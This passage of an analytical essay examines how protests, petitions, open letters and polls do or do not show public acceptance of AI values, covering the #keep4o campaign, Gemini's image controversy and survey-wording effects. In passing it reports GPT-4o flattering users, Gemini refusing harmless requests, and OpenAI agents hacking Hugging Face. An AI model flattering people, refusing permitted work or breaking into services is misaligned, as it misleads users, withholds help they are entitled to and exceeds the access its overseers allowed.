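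The 0.1% figure also counts people who could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, and Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that free users did not have the menu for selecting models. If one in ten daily users was a subscriber, 0.1% of all users was 1% of those who could have chosen GPT-4o. Subscribers also had to select it themselves because a newer model was the default. Some who liked it may have stopped using it once ChatGPT began switching models during sensitive conversations.

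Still, 1% of subscribers is a small group, and so is several times that number. Most people who could have used GPT-4o did not care enough to select it. This is good evidence that the campaign represented a minority of users by early 2026, but much weaker evidence that the majority approved of how the newer models behaved, since many in that majority had probably never opened the menu.

### An objection to the rule itself

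An earlier controversy was about values that a developer had chosen deliberately. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot posted pictures it had generated of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms, and similarly unhistorical pictures of popes and American founders. Gemini also refused some requests to depict white people. On 22 February, Google stopped it from generating images of people.

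The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained in a company blog post that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

Some critics objected only to the false history. Others, including Elon Musk, objected to Google's efforts to diversify the pictures and called them racist. Google gave way to the first complaint, about the soldiers, but not the second, so a report that it had "backed down" would have been only partly true. Raghavan defended showing a range of people when someone asks for football players or a person walking a dog. When Google began restoring the feature in August 2024, it presented the change as a product improvement.

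These complaints pass the object test more clearly than most of the #keep4o posts, because the critics had inferred the rule from the pictures and were arguing about whether Google should have it. But they are no better as evidence of what the public as a whole thinks. Before 2024, other critics had complained that image generators showed nearly every chief executive as a white man. Google would have received complaints about either default, and the volume of each depended on who was paying attention at the time.

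### Why companies give way

OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update in April 2025 for reasons beyond the number of complaints. The update conflicted with the Model Spec and raised safety concerns about people who were using ChatGPT for personal advice. So the reversal doesn't show that most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users disliked the flattery. People in the A/B test had apparently liked it, which could be consistent with the complaints if most users were mildly pleased by each answer while a minority noticed the pattern and were alarmed.

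OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August after feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", the two main groups of individual subscribers, according to its later notice. It did not claim to be following a majority. A small group can be enough to keep a model available if its members pay and feel strongly. Suppose a company has a million subscribers at $20 a month, and keeping an old model running costs $200,000 a month. If 2% would cancel over its removal, the company would lose $400,000 a month, so it keeps the model even though 98% would have stayed. If improvements to the new model later reduce the 2% to 0.5%, the loss falls to $100,000 a month and the company retires the old one. Neither decision depends on what the subscribers who would stay think of either model's values.

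OpenAI has not published its costs, but the order of events fits this account better than the idea that the company follows public opinion. Wu found that posting was highest around the final retirement in February 2026, above the peak of the previous August, yet OpenAI gave way only to the August protest. By February it had given two weeks' notice, offered a partial substitute and seen how few people still selected GPT-4o. The campaigners' earlier success also gave them a reason to post more the second time, whether or not more users agreed with them.

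## Marches, petitions and open letters

Unlike the campaigners who wanted GPT-4o back, most of the organised opponents of AI in 2025 and 2026 wanted less AI, or wanted it later. Few of them were asking for different AI values. Crowd size also depends on much besides opinion, so their protests don't establish what the public thinks of AI companies, and the small crowds don't prove that the public doesn't mind.

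### Marches and hunger strikes

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced models. In February 2026 it marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people. Hundreds marched through London again later in 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

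Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who leads the group Stop the AI Race in San Francisco, counted nearly 200 marchers in March 2026. Reports differ on the size of the group's march on 11 July. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) gives about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* gives over 200, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that a September rally under the same slogan drew about two dozen people.

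StopAI, a smaller group whose members take bigger risks, wants a permanent international ban. In February 2025, members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). One of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, was sentenced to two weeks in jail. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that about 20 people came to the press conference where the group announced her sentence. Another StopAI activist, Guido Reichstadter, fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters for 30 days in 2025. Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) reported that 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike there on 2 December 2026.

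The most widespread protest was a walkout on 20 October 2026. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched in August, organised rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. About two dozen people attended the rally at OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

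### Signatures

Far more people have signed petitions and open letters than have marched. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably.

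The *Statement on Superintelligence* had more than 700 signers on launch day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The total was almost 65,000 when the Future of Life Institute sent out that month's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The statement's website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by another group, Ekō. The institute's page of open letters has shown 134,015 for the same statement. These last two counts may come from different dates or methods, so a citation of either should name its source.

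The signers made public acceptance a condition for lifting the ban but didn't say how to measure it. A company could cite a billion weekly users as evidence of acceptance, and a critic could reply that most of them use ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as finding recipes, which doesn't show that they support lifting the ban.

Staff at AI companies wrote the other prominent appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, all employed at companies building the most advanced models. A day later the blogger thezvi reported 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools"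 for pacing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary.

### Data centres

Local campaigns against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, have had more tangible results. In a 2025 report, Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted 142 activist groups in 24 American states. It estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. Projects can stall for several reasons at once, so opposition may not account for the whole sum. Its effect is clearer in cases such as Tucson, Arizona, where the city council voted unanimously in August 2025 against a large development called Project Blue after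 residents objected to the water and electricity it would use.

Opponents of data centres also joined the October walkout. John Henry Williams, who organised the rally in central Denver, wanted a statewide moratorium and spoke about keeping data centres out of Colorado's communities, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*.

### What the demands were about

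Grouping the demands by object shows how few concerned the rules inside a model:

| Object | Demand | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace and danger | Every major AI company's chief executive should commit to pausing if all the others credibly do | Stop the AI Race |
| Pace and danger | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Signers of the October 2025 statement |
| Pace and danger | Develop tools for slowing AI | Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" |
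| Pace and danger | Ban AI development permanently | StopAI |
| Jobs and the economy | Prepare at once for a huge economic change | More than 200 economists, executives and others, July 2026 |
| Land, water and power | Stop or restrict data centres | Local groups |
| Who decides | Let citizens' assemblies or "the people" determine AI's future | Pull the Plug, Irreplaceable |
| Uses and behaviour | Keep limits on military AI | Google and OpenAI employees |

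The economists' appeal comes from CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026), and the slogan about the people from Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed "Pacing the Frontier". He presumably accepts the values his own company gave Claude, so signing a statement about the pace of AI development can't count as a rejection of AI values. Neither can opposing a data centre over its use of land or water. That use doesn't depend on the model's values, and a farmer who fights a data centre may have no complaint about the chatbot he uses.

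Some protesters do talk about values, but in a different sense. A marcher named Chris told a reporter in London that a very powerful AI could do "really crazy things" if it did not share human values. He feared that developers would fail to give AI good values, and someone could have that fear while agreeing with everything in Claude's constitution.

Demands about who decides are more relevant to public acceptance of AI values, because acceptance includes the judgement that the developer may set those values. A protester outside OpenAI carried a sign reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". The protester probably doubts that a company should write the rules for everybody's chatbot, but might mean only that Congress should protect jobs.

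Only the last row is directly about what AI should refuse to do. During the Pentagon dispute, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting limits on military use (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). In September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced a declaration asking governments to prohibit unacceptable AI uses and behaviours. Its 200 initial signers suggested possible prohibitions, such as on designing bioweapons and impersonating people, but did not set a final list.

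Neither a large march against the pace of AI nor the absence of marches about AI values would show whether people accept those values.

### Why most objectors stay at home

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people with a shared interest often fail to act on it. If protesters win a pause in AI development, everyone who wanted the pause gets it, including those who stayed at home, whom economists call free riders. Suppose a woman would value a pause at $1,000, and her presence on a march would raise the chance of getting one by one in a million. Marching is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, and she would have to give up a Saturday to do it.

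Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily. Two hundred households next to a proposed data centre may each expect to lose thousands of dollars in home value, and they notice when a neighbour misses a meeting. Fifty million people who are each slightly annoyed by a chatbot's political slant have no such reason to organise. Olson's theory therefore predicts more organised opposition to data centres than to AI values, even if more people object to the values. The #keep4o campaign also fits the theory, since many of its members felt they were losing a companion.

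People do march, which is a problem for Olson's argument. Some march from duty or anger, or because they enjoy the company, so turnout partly reflects who is inclined to protest. Kaufmyn, for example, had already spent short periods in jail over nuclear disarmament and international conflicts, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*.

Other people keep quiet because they fear disapproval. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes how each person who hides an objection makes objectors look rarer, which gives the next person more reason to hide theirs. When people discover how many others already agreed with them, opposition can seem to appear suddenly, as it did in Eastern Europe in 1989.

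The employees who wrote about military AI had noticed this problem, and said the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". An engineer who is too afraid for her career to object alone may object once she sees that hundreds of colleagues have signed.

But people can also fake an objection. Once Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, the two companies' employees had little to fear from signing, and some may have signed to please their managers. Signatures from people whose employers had not endorsed it are probably better evidence of conviction.

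### Granovetter's hundred people

In a 1978 article, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that the size of a crowd can be a very poor guide to opinion even when nobody is pretending. Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before she joins. His example is a riot, but the model applies equally well to a protest.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a protest once a certain number of others are protesting. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting, and the person with threshold 1 then joins. That makes two protesters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

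If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first protester still starts. Nobody joins, because the next two people are both waiting for a second protester. The protest ends with one person, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Let *F*(*r*) be the number of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. A crowd that starts from nothing grows until it reaches a size *r* at which *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the first square, *F*(*r*) = *r* + 1 for every *r* from 0 to 99, so people keep joining until all 100 are protesting. In the second, *F*(1) = 1, so the crowd stops at one person. If a passing tourist joined that person, both people with threshold 2 would follow, and soon everyone would be protesting.

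A reporter would describe an angry public after seeing the first square and a lone eccentric after seeing the second. Turnout at Stop the AI Race's events also varied, from at least 200 in July to about two dozen in September. The July march was on a Saturday and the September rally was on a Thursday morning, so the lower turnout doesn't mean that most of the July marchers had changed their minds.

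Campaigners can misuse Granovetter's example by claiming that a silent majority stands behind every small protest. Low turnout is compatible with widespread dissent but isn't evidence of it, because the second square would look the same if the other 99 people were content.

The companies have a similar problem among themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman's remark that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". If each company's threshold for pausing is that all the others pause first, none will start. Stop the AI Race asks chief executives to announce publicly that they would pause if the others did, which would at least reveal the thresholds. Such announcements would not be enough in a true prisoner's dilemma, because each company would gain by continuing while its rivals paused. The companies would also need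 a way to check on one another, which is among the tools that "Pacing the Frontier" could produce.

### When a few people look like a public

Protest can also make dissent look bigger than it is. The UA.News headline *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, on a story relayed from France 24, suggests a mass movement. If 50 rallies had each been the size of the one outside OpenAI, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationwide. Some rallies may have been much larger, but the number of cities doesn't show whether they were.

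Irreplaceable also listed 22 partner organisations, including the union National Nurses United. Belonging to the union doesn't mean a nurse has joined the campaign. Some of the groups are also connected, so adding up their supporters would count some people several times. Stop the AI Race and Evitable were both partners in the walkout, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes Evitable as a nonprofit loosely affiliated with StopAI.

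The Future of Life Institute checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names, so most of its signatures probably come from real people. But signing a statement takes only a minute, and these checks don't measure how much signers care. Almost 65,000 signatures, about nine in ten of the lower total and half of the higher one, came in the first few weeks, while the news was fresh. Signers who later lost interest or changed their minds are presumably still counted, since few people bother to withdraw a signature.

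### Telling strong protests from weak ones

A protest is better evidence of dissent if taking part costs something, if the participants come from different parts of society, if they keep at it, and if they agree on a specific demand. The events of 2025 and 2026 differ widely on these points:

| | Cost to each person | Breadth | Persistence | Specific demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StopAI's direct action | Very high: jail, fasting | Very narrow | Since 2024 | Yes, a permanent ban |
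| Stop the AI Race's marches | A few hours | Students, AI workers, residents | Several in 2026, uneven turnout | Yes, but marchers had many others |
| Superintelligence statement | Almost none | Very wide | Half to nine-tenths of signatures in the first weeks | Partly |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Low where the employer agreed | AI company staff only | One letter | Tools, not a slowdown |
| Data-centre campaigns | Evenings at meetings, sometimes legal fees | Mostly neighbours | Often months | Yes, one site or permit |

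An action that is strong in one of these qualities tends to be weak in another. Reichstadter's 30-day fast leaves no doubt about his sincerity, but hardly anyone will fast for that long, so it doesn't show how many people agree with him. The superintelligence statement has broad support but gives less evidence of what each signer believes. Its signers include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, partly because the text is so short. Even the signers don't all describe it in the same way. The institute announced in its newsletter that people had signed "to ban" superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

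Specific demands also come from the organisers more than from the crowd. Stop the AI Race has one demand, but its marchers in July complained about rents, job cuts, environmental harm and "slop", a term for low-quality AI output. At the Boston walkout, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association called for "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). He may well support a freeze on AI development, but he asked for a different way of running schools.

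The data-centre campaigns are the best evidence in the table, because residents gave up their evenings for months over a particular site, but they are evidence about land, water and electricity. QuitGPT's demonstrators came closer to AI values with their demand about autonomous weapons, which was one of several demands. Researchers could separate these motives by giving a short questionnaire to every tenth marcher, as sociologists have done at other demonstrations. They could ask which of the organisers' demands brought people there and whether they object to anything the chatbots themselves say or refuse to do.

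## Opinion polls on AI and question wording

Polls can reach people who would never march, sign a petition, complain or delete an app, because pollsters choose whom to ask rather than counting only those who come forward. In 2025 and 2026, pollsters asked Americans about regulation, trust in AI companies and who should be responsible for AI. Hardly any of their questions concerned AI values, and on some subjects a change of wording turned a majority into a minority.

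### Rising use and low confidence

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 people for the study. Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one. The newer question leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the change in wording probably didn't cause the rise.

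As use grew, the share of adults with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) includes a matching question on how much confidence people had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". The possible answers were a great deal, quite a bit, some, not too much, none and not sure. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts the share with little or no confidence in companies at 59%. Because the two shares add up to 126%, at least 26% of adults had little or no confidence in both.

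A November 2025 poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress, *National AI Toplines* (2025), found that 70% of 2,257 likely voters distrusted AI developers "to adequately prioritize safety" and 12% trusted them. This result was harsher than Pew's, but Pew's respondents could choose "some" confidence, while Demand Progress offered no such middle answer. The two polls also covered different groups and slightly different subjects, so an 11-point gap is not large.

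Public concern about AI has hardly changed. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of 3,488 adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% felt more excited than concerned. A year earlier, the figures were 50% and 10%. The public has therefore not become keener on AI, even though many people have started using chatbots.

National totals can't show whether the new users are among those worried about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, comes closer because it separates people by how much they use AI. In June and July 2026, 29% of heavy users expected AI's impact on the United States to be positive and 29% expected it to be negative. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. Among heavy users, 63% also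 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many people's heavy use of AI therefore doesn't mean they approve of it.

### Good for me, bad for society

Pollsters who ask whether AI does more good than harm get very different answers. YouGov's *Survey* (2026) asked the same 1,099 adult citizens two versions of the question in spring 2026, one about society and one about their own lives. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) asked 2,840 voters whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms or the reverse. The polling firm Second Raven reused a statement from Ipsos, that AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks". Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that Americans split 42% to 41% over the statement in Ipsos's 2025 poll. Second Raven's 500 respondents were much more favourable.

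| Poll | Subject | Favourable | Unfavourable | Both, neither or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Raven, October 2025 | AI products and services | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Verasight, April 2026 | Benefits against harms | 48% | 52% | None reported |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | Own life | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | Society | 31% | 46% | 25% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Self, next 20 years | 23% | 31% | 46% |
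| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Society, next 20 years | 16% | 40% | 44% |

A politician could cite Verasight to claim that almost half of voters think well of AI, or Pew to claim that only one adult in six does. Much of the difference arises because Verasight offered no middle option. If Pew had made the 44% who took neither side choose one, and they had split evenly, its result for society would have been 38% favourable and 62% unfavourable, closing about two-thirds of the 32-point gap in favourable answers.

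People also picture different things when they hear "AI". Second Raven used an AI interviewer to ask its respondents what they had in mind. Most had judged AI by its effects on individuals, such as saving time at work, and 62% of this group thought the benefits were greater. Another 36% had also considered effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance, and only 31% of that group thought so.

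Second Raven goes too far in concluding that people's answers depended entirely on what they had in mind, since someone who already dislikes AI may bring up job losses to explain why. But YouGov and Pew asked the same people about themselves and society, and in both surveys negative answers were more common for society. A person can like using a chatbot and still think AI is bad for the country, so a poll about personal benefit is little better than a usage count as evidence of acceptance.

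### Two campaigns and one question about state laws

In November 2025, Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI, and two groups published polls in the same week that each could cite as public support for its position. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, wanted national rules. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found that 71% of 1,978 registered voters preferred a single national policy on AI development to 50 states each making their own. The Institute for Family Studies asked about adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Its *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reported 57% against and 19% in favour.

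Others have since asked about the same subject, including the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation and published its results as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Poll | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | For or against using the defence bill to block state regulation | 19% for, 57% against |
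| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Federal or state governments taking the lead | 52% federal, 15% state, 33% not sure |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | For or against the federal government "blocking states from passing their own laws" | 31% for, 40% against, 30% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Bar state rules, allow them until Congress acts, or allow them indefinitely | 16%, 50%, 20% |

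These answers don't necessarily contradict one another. A voter can want one national law and also want her state to act until Congress passes it, which is the option half of the AI Policy Institute's respondents chose. Respondents couldn't express that view in TechNet's question or the question about the defence bill.

TechNet also didn't offer a "don't know" option on this question, though it did on most of the others. In Annenberg's poll, a third of people were undecided, and 78% of the rest preferred federal leadership, compared with 71% in TechNet's. TechNet's poll therefore didn't obviously exaggerate the preference for national rules among people who had one, but it couldn't show how many people had no preference. Undecided people can determine the result when they are made to choose. If YouGov had forced its undecided 30% to choose and two-thirds of them had backed the federal government,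 a majority would have supported blocking state laws.

Question order also affects answers. In a 1948 American experiment, 36% of people said the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries. The figure rose to 73% when interviewers first asked whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. TechNet asked respondents how concerning it would be if China were winning the AI race, and whether a single standard was important for American competitiveness, before asking the question about the states. It then presented more statements favoring a national policy and repeated the question. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%, and TechNet put the 75% at the top of its summary.

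The summary also misstated what people had agreed to. It reports that voters don't want state and local authorities to set "security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards". The question also included a second claim, that local authorities may lack the necessary knowledge, so respondents who agreed with only one of the two couldn't say so.

Campaigners on the other side also build arguments into their poll questions. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 70% of voters wanted Congress to leave state AI laws alone "because it could roll back protections for kids and teens". A voter who disagreed might have felt she was opposing children's safety.

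Even the choice between "forbid" and "not allow" can affect the answer. In 1940, 62% of Americans thought the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% thought it should forbid them. In TechNet's poll, 64% agreed that individual states "should not be able to control" AI development for the whole country, while 31% told YouGov they supported "blocking" state laws. Those two questions also differ in substance, so the choice of verb explains at most part of the gap.

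TechNet allowed a cleaner comparison on that item, because it put one version to 958 people and another to the remaining 1,020. The second version replaced "individual states" with "large states like California or Texas". Agreement was 64% with the first version and 60% with the second, while disagreement was 17% and 23%. A poll's margin of error doesn't cover small differences like these, because it measures only chance variation in who is sampled. Fox News warns readers of its May 2026 poll that question wording and order can also influence the results.

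### Agreeing with whatever the pollster suggests

Some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed this in the 1970s by giving opposite statements to two random groups. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of the other agreed that social conditions were more to blame. According to YouGov, the two main concerns in survey design are this bias and questions that offer a reason for only one side.

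The AI Policy Institute's highest figures come from agree-disagree questions. Between 82% and 86% of its 1,007 likely voters agreed with each of three statements about controlling AI, such as that the most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch. Support ranged from 59% to 78% on eight questions about federal oversight that didn't use agree-disagree answers. The two sets of questions cover different subjects, so the gap between them doesn't measure the bias from the agree-disagree format.

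Pollsters could measure how many people agree with any statement by reversing the statement for a random half of respondents. Suppose 82% of one half agree that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it is controllable, and 30% of the other half agree that companies should be free to build it before then. If everyone gives an answer, the totals add up to 112% instead of 100% because the 12% who agree with anything are counted in both. Without them, 70% agreed with the first statement because they believed it, out of the remaining 88%, so real support is 70/88, or about 80%. The bias would hardly matter in this case, but it could create a majority for either side if the public were more evenly divided.

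A poll result can also change for reasons other than bias. The AI Policy Institute found 57% support for banning a local data centre when the alternative was to build it without any AI-specific rules. When the alternative was to build it with safeguards, support for a ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre. A voter can consistently prefer a regulated data centre to a ban and a ban to an unregulated one, so the 57% figure is incomplete without the alternative that respondents were offered.

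Giving respondents information also changes their answers. In the experiment on parents and Claude Pro, reading about lower test scores raised support for keeping AI out of schoolwork by 13 points. If the information was fair, the informed answers are better evidence of parents' judgement, because the parents knew something relevant when they gave them.

### Who should be responsible

Two polls seem to disagree about who should control AI. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But when Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 43% named the companies developing AI, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party.

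The word "responsible" probably explains much of this. A driver is responsible for driving safely although the state writes the traffic laws, and a voter may likewise think companies must make AI safe under rules that somebody else sets. In the same Verasight survey, 57% wanted the government to regulate AI significantly. The number of options also matters. The answers "government" and "third party" together come to 54%, so a slight majority wanted someone other than the developer to have the main responsibility.

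The answers to these two questions don't establish who should write a chatbot's values. Polls about "AI safety" combine testing for dangerous capabilities with control over what a chatbot says. A voter might want government inspectors to test whether a model can help build a bioweapon, but be appalled if officials decided how it describes a disputed election.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a design that would suit the question better. Respondents choose between two proposals for regulating AI, which vary randomly in whether government authorities or technology firms write the rules, whether the aim is safety or innovation, and whether the rules are national or international. Because these features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much it matters who writes the rules, separately from what the rules are for. They could replace "regulation" with a particular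 rule, such as refusing to give voting advice, and vary who wrote it.

### Opinions people may not have

In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion, although there was no such act. Far fewer did when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion. People who answer may be guessing from the act's name, or may not want to look ignorant.

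A pollster could easily repeat this mistake with AI values. If she asked whether people approved of "the principles that guide ChatGPT's behaviour", many would answer without knowing that OpenAI has published any. Some would be judging how useful ChatGPT is, and others would be reacting to the word "principles". She could find out how many were guessing by also asking some respondents about invented principles. If 40% approved of the real principles and 35% approved of the invented ones, the 40% would provide almost no evidence of acceptance.

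In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse raised a more general doubt, that many people answer polls without having a settled view. He compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 65% took the same side twice, when 50% would have done so by tossing a coin. He called the unstable answers non-attitudes. If a share *s* of people have a settled view and the rest toss a coin, the share who answer consistently is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this equal to 65% gives *s* = 30%, so in this simple model 70% of people had no real opinion.

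The Annenberg survey allows a rough check for AI because 1,241 people answered it in both spring and summer 2026. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 on AI's impact on the country and 0.55 on building data centres in their area. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, this correlation equals *s* in Converse's model, so more than half would have settled views. The comparison is loose because Annenberg used five-point scales and the surveys were only four months apart. But people's reports of how often they used AI were hardly more stable, at 0.66, even though people know whether they use it, so correlations at this level don't show that people lack real views.

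People seem to have views on subjects they have had reason to think about. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents were not sure whether the government had done too little or too much about AI, while 33% were not sure whether federal or state governments should lead. The rules a chatbot follows are a more obscure subject than either, so a poll about them without a "not sure" option would probably record opinions that respondents did not have before being asked.

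### Acceptable for one use, unacceptable for another

Even people with a firm opinion of AI in general may judge particular uses differently. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated 100 ways of using or treating AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each person rated 12 items, so each item received about 70 ratings. The averages ran from 1.31 for letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. People with more experience of AI were more accepting overall, but the correlation was only 0.22, so experience accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's overall acceptance.

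Participants also ticked whether they considered each use risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. The shares who ticked each quality predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability. This figure may overstate how well the qualities explain people's judgements, since someone who dislikes a use may call it risky for that reason. When Eriksson and colleagues averaged the views of people who accepted a use and people who didn't, the qualities still predicted 47% of the variation.

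For uses by organisations, their equation is:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64*R* + 1.05*B* − 2.27*D* − 2.62*U* − 0.99*A*

Each letter is the share of people who tick risky (*R*), beneficial (*B*), dishonest (*D*), unnatural (*U*) or less accountable (*A*). Suppose the shares for a bank's assistant are 50%, 60%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The predicted rating is 4.1, just on the acceptable side of the midpoint. If customers learn that the assistant has secret instructions to favour the bank's products, and the share who call it dishonest rises to 70%, the predicted rating falls to 3.0. The equation describes differences between uses and doesn't prove that such a disclosure would have this effect, but it suggests why people who approve of an assistant may stop approving when they learn its rules.

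Two of the 100 items come close to the subject of AI values. Forcing a personal AI to do something "it was programmed to refuse" averaged 2.64, and a company giving an AI false training data to bias its results averaged 1.50. The first rating suggests some respect for refusals. But "forcing" is a loaded word, and the item doesn't specify what the AI was refusing to do. People might answer differently if it was refusing to help build a bomb than if it was refusing to write a murder scene for a novelist.

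Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) also found that acceptance depends on the use. In their study, *Why (Not) Use AI?*, 197 people judged ten possible systems and accepted AI that would replace workers, such as an AI lawyer, less readily than AI for personal health, such as digital medical advice. When they found a use unacceptable, they often reasoned from rules instead of weighing harms and benefits, so a more capable AI lawyer might not change their minds. Trust also varies by use. In YouGov's survey, 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions.

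### The case for polls

Pollsters can fairly reply that every other signal has worse problems. A company's usage figures leave out everyone who doesn't use its product. In Annenberg's summer survey, the 21% of adults who had not used AI in the past month were the most pessimistic group. Polls also count each person equally, apart from weighting the sample to match the population, whereas a few accounts wrote a large share of the #keep4o posts that Lai studied.

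Poll results depend heavily on how respondents are recruited. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) recruited partly through Reddit and a survey-exchange site. Of the 212 members of the public in their final sample, 90% opposed training AI on copyrighted work without consent. Such opposition may well be widespread, but results from people who volunteer for a survey about AI can't show that 90% of the public share it.

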